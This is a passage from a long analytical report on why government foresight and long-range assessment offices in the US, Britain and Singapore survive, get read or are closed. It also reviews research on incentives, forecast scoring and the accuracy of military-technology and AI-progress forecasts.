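| Office of Net Assessment (US) | Its director and the defense secretary | The secretary and a few senior officials | About 12 staff and $20 million for research | Pentagon directive | Abolished in March 2025; restored in reduced form that October |
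| Office of Technology Assessment (US) | Committees of Congress | Committees, their staff and the public | About 140 staff and $22 million a year | Act of 1972 | Lost its funding in 1995 |
| Foresight and horizon-scanning teams (Britain) | Chief scientific adviser, departments and later the Cabinet Office | Ministers and senior officials | Small teams | Administrative decision | Reorganised several times and kept |
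| Centre for Strategic Futures (Singapore) | Its own staff and senior civil servants | Senior civil servants | Small team | Administrative decision | Moved within the Prime Minister's Office and kept |

Only the Strategic Futures Group belonged to an intelligence organisation, and the Office of Technology Assessment mostly studied domestic technology. These histories are therefore better evidence about what keeps a foresight office open and its reports read than about how well intelligence agencies forecast foreign weapons.

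### A public report that nobody had ordered

The National Intelligence Council has brought together the views of US intelligence agencies since 1979. Its senior experts, the National Intelligence Officers, also represent the agencies at White House policy meetings, according to ODNI's *National Intelligence Council*. The White House requests many of the council's papers. An expert at the CIA or another agency usually writes a draft, and analysts at about a dozen other agencies comment on it, according to Axios' *Scoop*. The finished paper may be a single page on something in the news or a study that takes months.

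The council was therefore never protected from daily business, but from 1997 it also published *Global Trends*, an unclassified report issued about every four years on how the world might change over the next decade or two. The Strategic Futures Group, a small team inside the council, wrote the later editions. There have been seven editions, from *Global Trends 2010* to *Global Trends 2040*. ODNI describes them as a framework for policymakers early in each administration and a way to help citizens prepare for several possible futures.

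A new president's first months are a sensible time to deliver Global Trends, but no official had requested it to inform a particular decision, so none had to act on it. The January 2017 edition included a scenario in which a pandemic in 2023 sharply reduced global travel. The scenario was not a forecast, but a pandemic was worth preparing for, and COVID-19 arrived three years earlier than the imagined one. It is hard to name a decision that any edition of Global Trends changed.

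The influence of the council's formal estimates is easier to trace. In 2007 it judged that Iran had stopped work on nuclear weapon design in 2003, and President George W. Bush wrote in his memoirs that this had tied his hands on military action. That estimate was mostly about what Iran had already done, and it answered a question officials were asking at the time.

### The 2025 changes at the council

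In spring 2025 the council contradicted President Trump on an urgent subject by concluding that Venezuela's government did not control the Venezuelan gang Tren de Aragua. Trump had claimed that it did, and had invoked the Alien Enemies Act, a wartime law, to deport suspected members of the gang. In April Joe Kent, the acting chief of staff to Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard, wrote to intelligence officials that "some rewriting" was needed so that nobody could use the council's assessment against her or the president.

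In May Gabbard dismissed the council's acting chair, Michael Collins, and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof, who had earlier directed the Strategic Futures Group. Her office told Axios that the dismissals were part of an effort to end the "weaponization and politicization" of intelligence. She then required that either she or William Ruger, one of her deputies, approve every council report. One intelligence official said the extra steps had reduced the flow of reports to "a trickle", and another US official agreed that the council was publishing less.

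Gabbard's office answered that directors and their deputies normally review reports before publication, but confirmed that the reviews had become more comprehensive. A former member of the council said he had never heard of so much intervention. Neither side gave report counts, so the size of the slowdown is unknown.

ODNI closed the Strategic Futures Group in August as part of a reorganisation that Gabbard called ODNI 2.0. She planned to shrink her office by nearly half and save more than $700 million a year. According to ODNI's *Fact Sheet* on the plan, she also moved the council to ODNI's main campus and closed the External Research Council, a group of outside advisers that her office described as political appointees.

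ODNI complained that the futures group had neglected its purpose, long-range forecasting, and that members of the "deep state" had used it to push a partisan agenda. Gabbard abandoned the 2025 Global Trends report after her team reviewed a draft and decided that it violated professional standards of analysis to promote an agenda that "ran counter to all of the current President's national security priorities".

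Jake Sullivan, President Biden's former national security adviser, denied that Global Trends had ever pursued a political agenda and called the attack on its staff "offensive and wrong". He said the country might now be less prepared for threats such as climate change. Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent* reports his reply and former officials' suggestion that the draft's treatment of climate change had become an obstacle to the Trump administration's support for fossil fuels.

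ODNI has not published the draft, so outsiders cannot tell who is right about its quality. A report that broke analytic standards would deserve rejection under any president, but the fact sheet doesn't identify any faulty passage. Disagreeing with the president's priorities is not an analytic error, and a study of the next twenty years is probably most useful to a president when it shows that one of those priorities rests on a mistake.

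Sullivan had a reason to defend the report, since the staff had done much of the work on it under Biden. His warning about preparedness also depends on earlier editions having helped the government prepare, and there is little public evidence that they did.

Cost does not seem to have been the main reason for the closure. The fact sheet lists expected savings for several other units, including $7 million a year from the centre on foreign influence and about $29 million from the one on weapons proliferation and biosecurity, but none for the futures group.

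In the same document, Gabbard also told the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research on new tools for the agencies, to work on near-term problems instead of "long-term concepts that may or may not be relevant". This instruction has received less attention but bears more directly on tasking. The National Commission had complained in 2013 that the agencies' research already leaned too far towards immediate needs, and Gabbard, as head of US intelligence, openly ordered a further shift in that direction. The research agency does not write assessments of foreign technology, so the order shows what she preferred but not what analysts then produced.

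### The council in 2026

Gabbard resigned in May 2026, and her temporary replacement, Bill Pulte, removed roughly 50 career and political staff within days (DiMolfetta, 2026, *ODNI deputy director pushed out amid Pulte shakeup*). This time, a source cited in CBS News' *ODNI under Pulte fires 6 staff, sends 45 back to home agencies* (2026) gave a different kind of justification, saying that these staff had no tasks or outdated ones.

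Ruger also left, and several of the council's senior staff reportedly went with him, according to *Estimating the estimators* by Tom Griffin, who writes about the history of intelligence. Griffin also reports that in late July the Senate confirmed Jay Clayton, a lawyer, as the new director. Clayton has since taken office, according to ODNI's *Jay Clayton Sworn In As Director Of National Intelligence*.

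The council itself survived and still wrote things the White House might not have wanted to hear. In March 2026 the *Washington Post* revealed a council report concluding that even a large American attack was unlikely to remove Iran's rulers. The administration would not say whether Trump had been briefed on it before he attacked. The report is some evidence against the strongest fears about the 2025 dismissals, but other analysts may still have learned to be careful. In *What They Want to Hear*, Curlee (2026) argues that firings and withdrawn security clearances are teaching intelligence staff that only silence will protect their jobs.

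By late 2026, no replacement for the Strategic Futures Group was publicly known, and the latest edition of Global Trends dated from March 2021. A future director could order another edition, but it would take months of work, and a new team would have to start without the people who knew how to produce one.

### The Pentagon's private think tank

The Office of Net Assessment had a very different relationship with its readers. From 1973 its director was a principal assistant to the defense secretary, according to a Department of Defense list of key officials (2026). The office's job was to compare American military strength with that of other countries and to identify emerging threats and opportunities, which is broader than ordinary intelligence analysis, which studies the foreign side.

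Andrew Marshall held that post until January 2015, when he was 93. His successor, James Baker, stayed for almost ten years. Long tenure removes one disincentive to long-range work, because a director who stays for decades may see a long-range judgment come true. Few agencies could copy this, and keeping one director for 41 years also carries the risk that he is wrong about something important the whole time.

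According to CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, the office had about a dozen staff and a research budget of roughly $20 million, much of which paid outside researchers. Eliot Cohen, a political scientist and former State Department official, wrote that some of its studies went to "only one or two consumers" (quoted in The New York Times, 2025). The newspaper also reported that the office's high-risk research sometimes gave the military no tangible or immediate result.

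A foresight office can influence policy with only one or two readers if one of them is the defense secretary. In 1986 Caspar Weinberger, President Reagan's defense secretary, adopted "competitive strategies" as an official theme. Marshall had developed the idea, which was to pick the kinds of military competition that would cost the Soviet Union the most. Its effect on policy is documented, but historians still disagree about how much it contributed to the end of the Cold War.

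CNAS also credits the office with foreseeing China's military challenge several decades early. But CNAS was arguing against the office's closure and did not list its failures alongside its successes. An office that funded risky studies for half a century would probably have been right about some major subjects by chance.

On 13 March 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth abolished the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment. His memo sent its civilian employees to other "mission critical positions", returned its military staff to their services, and gave his deputy 30 days to produce a plan for rebuilding the office in line with Hegseth's priorities (quoted in Small Wars Journal, 2025). The Pentagon's spokesman said the decision would focus resources on "the most pressing national security challenges" and promised that forward-looking assessments would continue (quoted in Breaking Defense, 2025).

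This official reason is close to the complaint about current crises. *Lights Out at the Office of Net Assessment* (2025), from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, describes the closure as a move towards short-term priorities that could help China. Other explanations are possible. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, had for years criticised the office's contracts and questioned whether it was doing its job. The Hill's opinion article *Eliminating the Pentagon’s think tank is a senseless mistake* (2025) called the decision "vendetta-driven". Hegseth did not publicly object to any particular study.

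He restored the office about seven months later, in October 2025, with a smaller budget and lower status, the *Washington Post* reported. Yet the Pentagon's August 2026 list of key officials still shows the director's post as abolished, with no successor to Baker. Both records can be right, because the list covers senior posts and a downgraded office might not have one. The lower status may be a serious loss for an office whose main advantage was direct access to the secretary.

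### Congress's technology office

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972, and the office began work in 1974. Committees requested studies, and a board of six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties, decided which ones went ahead. By the time it closed, the office had about 140 permanent staff and had produced some 750 studies on subjects from energy to medicine.

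Congress could act on the studies its committees requested from the Office of Technology Assessment. In 1983, for example, one such study found little scientific support for using polygraphs to screen employees. Members of Congress drew on the finding in the debates that led to a 1988 law, which stopped most private employers from using polygraphs this way.

The office's studies often took well over a year. This gave the staff time to consult many outside experts, but a committee could finish with a bill before the study arrived. The office protected its time fairly well, but this made its work somewhat less useful, even to the readers who had requested it.

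Republicans won both houses of Congress in 1994 and promised to reduce Congress's own spending. Many of them considered the Office of Technology Assessment wasteful and hostile to their party. Some had not forgiven it for studies in the 1980s that cast doubt on Reagan's plan for a missile shield. Amo Houghton, a Republican congressman, led an attempt to save the office, but Congress ended its funding and it closed in September 1995.

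The 1972 law that created the Office of Technology Assessment is still in force. It protected the office better than a Pentagon directive would have, since nobody could abolish the office with a memo, but later Congresses could still refuse to fund it. Bills to restart the office have failed repeatedly. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, has taken over some of the work and set up a larger science and technology team in 2019. Technology assessment has thus returned in part and in a different form, as the Office of Net Assessment did.

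### Britain's repeated reorganisations

Britain's Foresight programme began in 1994 and later became part of the Government Office for Science, which supports the government's chief scientific adviser. Ministers usually sponsored its large projects, so each report had at least one intended reader. A 2007 report on obesity projected that more than half of British adults could be obese by 2050, and the government drew on it for a national strategy the following year.

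Other departments had their own horizon-scanning teams, which searched systematically for early signs of developments that might later matter to policy. In 2013 Jon Day, who chaired the committee that agrees British intelligence assessments, reviewed all this work for the Cabinet Office, the department that coordinates the government. The Day Review found that there was plenty of activity but it was poorly coordinated, and that too little of the work reached decision-makers. Day wanted stronger central leadership. The cabinet secretary, the prime minister's most senior official adviser, then chaired a new group of senior officials to oversee the work, supported by a small team in the Cabinet Office.

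A year later the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee examined the result in a report called *Government horizon scanning*. Day had tried to bring the work closer to senior officials, but the committee thought the new arrangements gave the Government Office for Science too small a role and were too closed to outside experts. It wanted the programme based in the science office, with a minister clearly responsible for it. Later in 2014 the government combined the Cabinet Office and science office teams, which was roughly a compromise.

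In July 2025 the British government published its first *Chronic Risks Analysis*, which describes 26 slow-moving problems that could gradually weaken the country's economy, security or way of life. By then, Britain's public register of national risks had come to focus on acute risks, such as a terrorist attack or a flood. Because there are now two lists, slow risks are no longer ranked against acute ones. The public description of the American priorities framework includes no similar separate list.

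Officials can still read the acute list and ignore the separate chronic one, and it is too early to know whether the analysis has changed any spending. Britain offers stronger evidence that a foresight programme can survive. Foresight has existed under Conservative and Labour governments and through three changes of the party in power, even though ministers and officials have kept changing where horizon scanning belongs.

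### Singapore's centre for the future

Singapore's Ministry of Defence began experimenting with scenario planning in the 1980s, after the oil company Shell had made the method famous. Planners write several plausible stories about the future and ask whether today's policies would work in each. The government opened a scenario office under the prime minister in 1995 and added the Centre for Strategic Futures in 2009. In 2015 the centre joined the Strategy Group, a unit in the Prime Minister's Office that coordinates plans across ministries.

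The centre chooses much of its own research, but senior civil servants are close by and help decide what matters. Its staff also train officials from other ministries, which gives the centre readers who understand the method. This partly answers Simon's worry about unused plans.

The best-known example of influence predates the centre. In 1997 government planners described one future in which Singaporeans treated their country like a hotel and another in which social divisions split it. Officials credit these scenarios with encouraging Singapore 21, a national programme on social cohesion. Their account is plausible, but the government was already interested in social cohesion, and these officials helped build the foresight system.

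Singapore is a poor test of whether other countries could copy the arrangement. The same party has governed since 1959, and senior officials can expect to work with it for many years. A long-range study is therefore less likely to come from a previous government that the current one distrusts. The centre has also never gone through a change of the party in power. Such a change ended the Office of Technology Assessment and preceded both American closures in 2025.

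### Distance and readership

American intelligence analysts have argued for decades about how close they should be to policymakers. Sherman Kent, who helped build the CIA's system of estimates, thought analysts should "stand behind" policymakers "with the book opened at the right page", pointing out neglected facts without choosing the policy. Griffin contrasts this with the view of Paul Wolfowitz, later a senior Pentagon official, who complained in 1995 that analysts sometimes hid ignorance or bias behind their independence. Wolfowitz often thought his own opinion was as well informed as theirs.

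Kent's arrangement protects analysts from pressure, but Wolfowitz describes how they can lose readers as a result. A foresight office that works beside its customers gets more readers than one far away, but it also gets more daily requests, which take time from long-range work.

Suppose an office has 12 analysts, and each could write one long study a year if nobody interrupted. Officials are more likely to use a study the more time the analysts spend helping them with daily requests.

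| Time spent on daily requests | Studies written in a year | Chance that officials use each study | Studies used in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12 | 5% | 0.6 |
| 25% | 9 | 20% | 1.8 |
| 50% | 6 | 35% | 2.1 |
| 90% | 1.2 | 50% | 0.6 |

The isolated office writes ten times as many studies as the busiest one, but officials use the same number from each. In this example the best choice lies between those two, and a manager who counted only studies or only grateful customers could miss it. Its exact position depends on the percentages, which are invented. If officials would use 20% of the studies even from an office that gave them no daily help, the isolated office would have 2.4 studies used and would be the best of the four.

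The example leaves out how working closely with officials affects what the studies conclude. An analyst who spends half the week helping an official may avoid a finding that would embarrass that official. Officials would then use more of the studies, but the studies would be less valuable.

The five histories fit the trade-off only partly. Global Trends fits it best, since its staff had time, wrote for everyone and had little visible effect on policy. The Day Review found a similar problem in Britain, where senior officials were not seeing enough of the horizon scanning being done. When that work moved closer to those officials, it drew the complaint about lost openness, which the simple version of the trade-off doesn't predict.

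For decades, the Office of Net Assessment seems to have avoided the trade-off between being close to the defense secretary and having time for long studies. The secretary could get daily reports from many other places, so he didn't need them from the office. What a customer expects from an office may matter more than how close the two are. An intelligence unit would find this arrangement harder to copy if its customers also relied on it for current reporting, as the White House relies on the National Intelligence Council.

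The Office of Technology Assessment was also close to its readers, but the committees that commissioned its studies could wait a year or more for the results. Simon's second problem, that nobody uses the plans, was less of a problem there because the committees had asked for the studies. This supports the trial his theory suggests, in which a long study gets a named reader and a firm deadline.

Having readers did not guarantee that these offices would survive. The technology office lost its budget even though it had readers in both parties. The Office of Net Assessment reported directly to the defense secretary, which helped it until a secretary decided to close it. An office with one powerful reader depends heavily on that person, but a wider readership may not include anyone willing to defend the office.

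### Unread or unwelcome

Officials close foresight offices for different reasons, and the reason affects what a closure shows about tasking. If nobody uses an office's work, closing it may be sensible, or it may be a sign that officials are too busy with today's problems. If officials close an office because they dislike its findings, they cared enough about its work to want it stopped, so a lack of time or demand does not explain the closure.

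If officials closed a foresight office because it was irrelevant, it probably had few readers, and they probably called it wasteful or slow without objecting to its findings. They would probably have treated an office whose findings they liked the same way. If they closed it because of its findings, they are more likely to have acted soon after a particular report and complained about its contents. They may also have called the office wasteful, because that sounds better than objecting to what it found.

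By these standards, Global Trends seems to have been closed mostly because its findings were unwelcome. ODNI did accuse the futures group of neglecting long-range forecasting, but Gabbard's team read the draft carefully, objected to its politics and compared it with the president's priorities. If the draft was partisan, as ODNI said, the closure was a response to bad analysis, but officials were still reacting to its contents rather than its twenty-year horizon.

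It is less clear whether a preference for urgent work explains the closure of the Office of Net Assessment. Hegseth's spokesman talked about pressing challenges, the office's results were often slow to appear, and some of its studies had hardly any readers, all of which fits that explanation. But $20 million is a very small saving for the Pentagon, and the plan to rebuild the office around Hegseth's priorities suggests he wanted different long-range work as well as less of it. He probably didn't think the function was useless, since the office returned in October.

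Congress had two reasons to end the office's funding in 1995. The new majority had promised to cut Congress's own budget, and slow studies were easy to cut. Many of its members also distrusted the office's conclusions. A single budget vote doesn't show how much each motive mattered, because either could lead a member to vote to end the funding.

Unwelcome findings put intelligence officials at risk whether their work was current or long-range. Three months before Gabbard closed the futures group, she dismissed the leaders of the National Intelligence Council over a report on Venezuela. That report was current intelligence about a policy the president was then carrying out, so an objection to long-range work alone would not explain the dismissals.

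Long-range analysts may still be easier to punish than those who cover current events. A president needs someone to report on this week's war, so Gabbard kept the council after removing its leaders. Nobody urgently needed the next edition of Global Trends, so she could close the group that wrote it without interrupting daily intelligence. The hypothetical manager who gave up chip research could also do so without disrupting daily reporting, although he did not object to what the analysts might find.

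## Statistical and experimental tests

Interviews and the histories of closed offices do not settle whether people who prepare for distant problems go unrewarded, or whether long-range forecasts are accurate enough to deserve a reward. Researchers can study both questions quantitatively, but nobody has done so by changing the tasking of a working intelligence agency. The evidence comes instead from studies of voters, factory workers, teachers and volunteers, and from collections of old forecasts.

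### Voters and disasters

Many of the most powerful intelligence customers are elected or work for someone who is. If voters ignore foresight, these officials have less reason to ask for it. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) tested whether voters ignore foresight in American disaster spending. They combined presidential election results from 1988 to 2004 with records of disaster damage and federal spending in nearly all of the 3,141 US counties. From 1985 to 2004 the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief after disasters, such as payments to farmers who lost crops, and $195 million a year on preparing for them, through measures such as flood control.

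Healy and Malhotra controlled for each county's usual party leaning, years that were bad for any president, disaster damage, and how the president's party had done in the county at the previous election. This let them test whether counties that received unusually high spending in the three years before an election swung towards the president's party.

An increase in relief spending from $1 to $10 per person was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points in vote share, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000 of relief. The estimated effect of preparedness spending was slightly below zero, and even the upper end of its 95% confidence interval was only about a sixth of the effect of relief.

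Yet a 1% increase in preparedness spending cost about $6.7 million and reduced damage over the next election cycle by about $49.4 million, or $7.37 for every dollar spent. Including later years, Healy and Malhotra estimate the benefit at about $15 per dollar. These estimates are uncertain, and the margin of error on the first runs from about $1.60 to $13. They are also averages, so the next project may be worth less than those already built.

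Healy and Malhotra doubted that voters neglect preparedness because they care only about the present. Voters ignored preparedness projects even when the government started and finished them within one presidential term. They also responded about as much to relief over three years as to relief in the final year alone. Their response depended on who got the money. Direct payments to individuals won votes, but equally immediate collective relief, such as clearing debris, won none. Only 0.4% of preparedness spending went to individuals, so the data can't show whether voters would reward preparedness spending paid directly to them.

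This suggests that officials who use intelligence might prefer a daily item to a ten-year study because they benefit from it personally, and not because the benefit comes sooner. The daily item saves a particular official from looking uninformed that morning, while the study benefits the government as a whole. This is only an analogy, but it would explain why military planners, who have to choose weapons themselves, value some long-range work.

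Voters may reward preparedness if they can see it. In the late 1990s a federal programme called Project Impact gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million and involved local businesses and leaders. Between 1996 and 2000 the Democrats, who held the presidency, did 1.9 points better in participating counties than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra call this only suggestive because other differences between the counties could explain it. Public attention to a risk can also fade. In late 2006, a year after Hurricane Katrina, 30% of New Orleans residents put repairing levees and pumps among their top two priorities. By mid-2008 only 2% of voters there named flood protection as the top concern, though the two polls didn't ask quite the same question.

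A later study in the journal *Political Behavior* found that opposition to preparedness spending came from a lack of information about its advantages, not from a lack of experience with disasters, according to Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021). A government would find it much harder to publicise a secret assessment that led it to buy the right radar than a levee that held.

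### Countable work in factories and schools

The voter study concerns what officials want. Economists have tested the multitask model in real workplaces, looking at what workers do when an employer rewards only the work it can count.

In *Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (2018), Hong, Hossain and colleagues offered 126 workers in Chinese factories a bonus for quantity. Workers on a flat wage produced much more, but the quality of their work fell sharply. Workers already paid by the piece produced slightly more, with no loss of quality. Intelligence analysts earn salaries, so the flat-wage workers are the closer match, and a small extra reward for daily items could shift analysts' effort considerably toward those items. But the factory bonus was cash, while an analyst's reward is mostly recognition or a better chance of promotion.

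An experiment in Kenya comes closer to the choice between short-term and long-term work. Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer (2010), in *Teacher Incentives*, studied 100 primary schools, half of which were in a programme that gave teachers prizes for their pupils' exam results. The teachers didn't come to school more often or set more homework, but they held more exam preparation sessions. Scores rose during the programme, but the gains did not last after it ended. The teachers had worked to raise exam scores and neglected the lasting learning the scores were supposed to measure, much as Holmstrom and Milgrom feared in their own school example.

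Paying for quantity has not lowered quality in every experiment. In *Carrots That Look Like Sticks*, Al-Ubaydli, Andersen and colleagues (2015) hired temporary workers to fill envelopes and found that paying by the envelope did not make the work sloppier. They suggest that the workers took this form of pay as a sign that the employer could check quality. An analyst whose forecast comes due in fifteen years has little reason to expect a check, so the result probably offers agencies little reassurance.

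### Judging results or method

An agency that can't wait fifteen years for a result could reward good method instead. Early laboratory work supported this approach. In *Effects of Procedural and Outcome Accountability on Judgment Quality* (1996), Siegel-Jacobs and Yates found that people made better judgments when they expected to explain how they had reached them. Expecting to answer only for the result did not help and could make judgments more erratic.

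The results of a longer experiment suggested the opposite. In *Accountability and Adaptive Performance under Uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to be held accountable for their accuracy, their method, both or neither. After ten months, forecasters who were held accountable were more accurate than those who were not. Those accountable for accuracy were more accurate than those accountable for method, and their lead grew over time. But those accountable for method shared knowledge more effectively, which made others who read their explanations more accurate. Forecasters accountable for both were fairly accurate and shared knowledge fairly well.

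The two experiments may have produced different results because the second gave people time to learn. A forecaster who sees dozens of results in ten months can discover which habits work. Someone who writes one study of foreign chip research sees no result for years, so judging them on accuracy would teach them nothing in the meantime. Rewarding method is then the only practical choice, even though it did less for accuracy than rewarding accuracy itself where researchers could compare the two. It might also help customers more, since they need to understand an argument before they can act on it.

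### How to score a forecast

Most of the accuracy studies score probabilities. Canadian intelligence analysts attached numbers to many of their judgments. Policy Options, a Canadian magazine, prints an example, with the names removed, in which the analyst thought it "very unlikely [1/10]" that either of two countries would decide to launch a war in the next six months.

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

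No war: (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01

War: (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81

Lower scores are better. A person who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. Some researchers add the scores for "war" and "no war" together, which doubles every figure, so studies can be compared directly only if they use the same scale.

If the true chance of war is 10%, a forecast of 10% will have an average Brier score of 0.09, where lower is better. A forecast of 0% will average 0.10, and one of 30% will average 0.13. An analyst therefore can't improve the expected score by sounding more certain, or more worried, than the evidence justifies.

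But the score penalizes a missed war and a false alarm equally. In a made-up case, two analysts each assess 100 tense borders, and war breaks out at one of them.

| Analyst | Forecasts | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Never warns | 0% for all 100 borders | 0.010 |
| Warns about ten borders, including the right one | 50% for those ten, 0% for the rest | 0.025 |

An analyst can have a better accuracy score than a colleague yet miss the only war, which the colleague predicted. Most presidents would probably prefer the colleague. Tetlock and Mellers raise the same objection to such scores in *Judging political judgment* (2014), writing that analysts who were wrong only once, but missed World War III, "should not expect public acclaim".

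### Political forecasts

The best-known study of expert forecasts is the psychologist Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Over nearly twenty years, 284 experts made about 82,000 probability estimates on political and economic questions. On average they did little better than someone who gave every outcome the same chance, and simple rules that extended recent trends beat them. Experts who relied on one big theory did worse than those who drew on several. The results were worst for long-range forecasts, often five years or more ahead.

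This is the best evidence for the view that long-range political analysis is unreliable. But the experts were anonymous and, as Tetlock and Mellers point out, did not feel accountable for what they wrote, so the evidence may not apply under other conditions.

From 2011 to 2015, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, the US agency that Gabbard later told to focus on near-term problems, paid five university groups to compete at forecasting. Volunteers answered hundreds of questions that intelligence analysts might face, and the group with the best Brier scores won. *Developing Decision-Making Expertise in Professional Sports Staff* gives the example of whether North Korea would launch a multi-stage missile before 10 May 2014.

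Tetlock and Mellers led the winning group in the forecasting tournament. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* covers two years of the tournament, with more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 people on 199 events. Some people were consistently more accurate than others. Training in probability and working in teams that discussed their reasons both improved accuracy. These findings show that people can get better at forecasting, at least when the answers arrive quickly.

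It is less clear whether the volunteers beat professional analysts. A *Washington Post* columnist reported that the tournament's methods produced better forecasts than the intelligence agencies did. Researchers also compared ordinary intelligence reports with the agencies' secret prediction market, in which staff traded on future events. The reports mostly gave judgments in words, so readers had to guess the probabilities. *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports* objects that these guesses closely followed the readers' own opinions. The comparison may therefore have measured the readers' accuracy rather than the reports'.

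The Canadian data don't have this problem because the analysts supplied the numbers themselves. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) scored 1,514 forecasts from real intelligence reports. According to *Researchers measure accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Yirka, 2014), the analysts worked on the Middle East and Africa for Canada's Intelligence Assessment Secretariat. Most events they called likely happened, and senior analysts did better than junior ones.

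*Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* reports that the analysts' forecasts explained 76% of the variation in outcomes. This measure runs from 0%, for giving every question the same probability, to 100%, for being certain and right every time. It is easy to confuse with the share of forecasts that were right. A 2014 blog post, *Forecasting can be useful, but only if done well*, repeats a press account that the analysts were right about three-quarters of the time.

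The results are impressive, but 59% of the forecasts looked less than six months ahead and 96% less than a year, leaving only about 60 longer ones. Many questions were also easy. According to Tetlock and Mellers, the analysts earned a nearly perfect score of 0 or 0.01 more than half the time. Experts later rated 55% of the questions as "harder", but they already knew the answers. The study's title refers to strategic intelligence, but its evidence is almost entirely about the near future.

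### Military technology over 20 to 30 years

The study closest to long-horizon technology assessment gives a much more hopeful picture. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, collected 1990s predictions about the weapons of 2020 from five sources, including a think-tank report, a news magazine article and a novel by an Army intelligence officer. One prediction was that swarms of armed drones would be able to destroy many ground targets.

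Kott and Perconti reduced these texts to 81 short statements. Ten senior Army scientists then judged the statements in their fields, scoring each 1 if true, 0 if false and in between if partly true. A technology counted if any advanced country had built and tested a working system, put one on sale or used one even experimentally. The average score was 0.76. Statements about sensors, communications and computing averaged 0.87, compared with 0.65 for those about weapons, armour and vehicles.

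Several of Kott and Perconti's choices made the forecasts easier to get right or harder to interpret. They dropped statements that were too vague, which probably raised the standard, but they gave half a point to half-true statements. They also removed the forecasters' caveats, so "possible if research succeeds" became an unconditional prediction. That could have lowered a careful forecaster's score or raised a lucky one's. If only statements that are more than half true count, 59 of the 81 (73%) pass.

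The larger problem is that nobody knows how an uninformed person would have scored. Some of the weapons on the list, such as a precision-guided mortar round, were fairly natural extensions of what armies already had or were developing in the 1990s. A reader who ticked "yes" for every sensible-sounding idea might have done quite well. Kott and Perconti also did not count important technologies that the forecasters missed, which they describe as a profound limitation. Those omissions matter most to an agency whose job is to prevent surprise.

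Both men worked for the Army Research Laboratory, which had an interest in showing that long-term research is worth planning. *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (2025), their paper for the NATO Defense College, again put accuracy at 76% or better. In *The Future of War Technology Whispers to Us From the Past*, published in War on the Rocks, Kott argued that better forecasting could have warned the Army against Future Combat Systems, a failed weapons programme that depended on technology decades away. His accuracy study did not test whether forecasts are useful in this way.

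Other studies of long-range forecasts report widely different success rates. In 2013 Fye and colleagues found that 38% to 39% of technology forecasts for up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of those for 11 or more years ahead did. Albright found in 2002 that forecasts made in 1967 for the year 2000 were about 80% correct on computers and communications and less than 50% correct on everything else. A study of mental health care found that 13 of 18 predictions were right after 30 years, though coin tosses would do at least that well about one time in twenty. Albright found, as did Kott and Perconti, that forecasts about information technology did best. Albright thought this was because computers had been getting cheaper and more capable at a steady rate for years.

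### Forecasts of AI progress

Forecasts about AI are a harder and more recent test of whether people can foresee information technology. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people for predictions about AI and other risks. Some were specialists, and others were "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores their forecasts on the first 38 questions with known answers.

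The superforecasters and the specialists both expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. Across four tests of AI ability, the superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and the specialists gave them 24.6%. But both groups were too optimistic about climate technology. They expected machines to capture at least 32 times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as the machines did. Experts' errors evidently differ by technology, so an agency couldn't fix its forecasts by always assuming faster progress.

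Later forecasts of AI had mixed results. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a survey of 421 people, open from November 2024 to January 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median answers with the outcomes. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in April 2025, predicted progress that was too fast. The AI Futures Project's assessment of its own scenario, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), concluded that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace.

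| Date of forecast | Forecast | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025: 2.3% chance (superforecasters), 8.6% (specialists) | Achieved in July 2025 | Too slow |
| Winter 2024–25 | 40% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2025 | 40.7% | Almost none |
| Winter 2024–25 | 62% on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, by the end of 2025 | 82% | Too slow |
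| Winter 2024–25 | $16 billion in combined annualised revenue for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $30.4 billion | Too slow |
| Winter 2024–25 | 2% of Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem | About 0.6% | Too high |
| April 2025 | 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by mid-2025 | 74.5% | Too fast |
| Spring 2026 | By the end of 2026, AI would complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with 80% success | 3 hours 6 minutes by 8 May | Probably too slow |

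The 2026 forecast in the last row comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys specialists, superforecasters and the public. When the survey opened on 20 April, the best result was 1.5 hours. A new model almost reached the experts' year-end figure before the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

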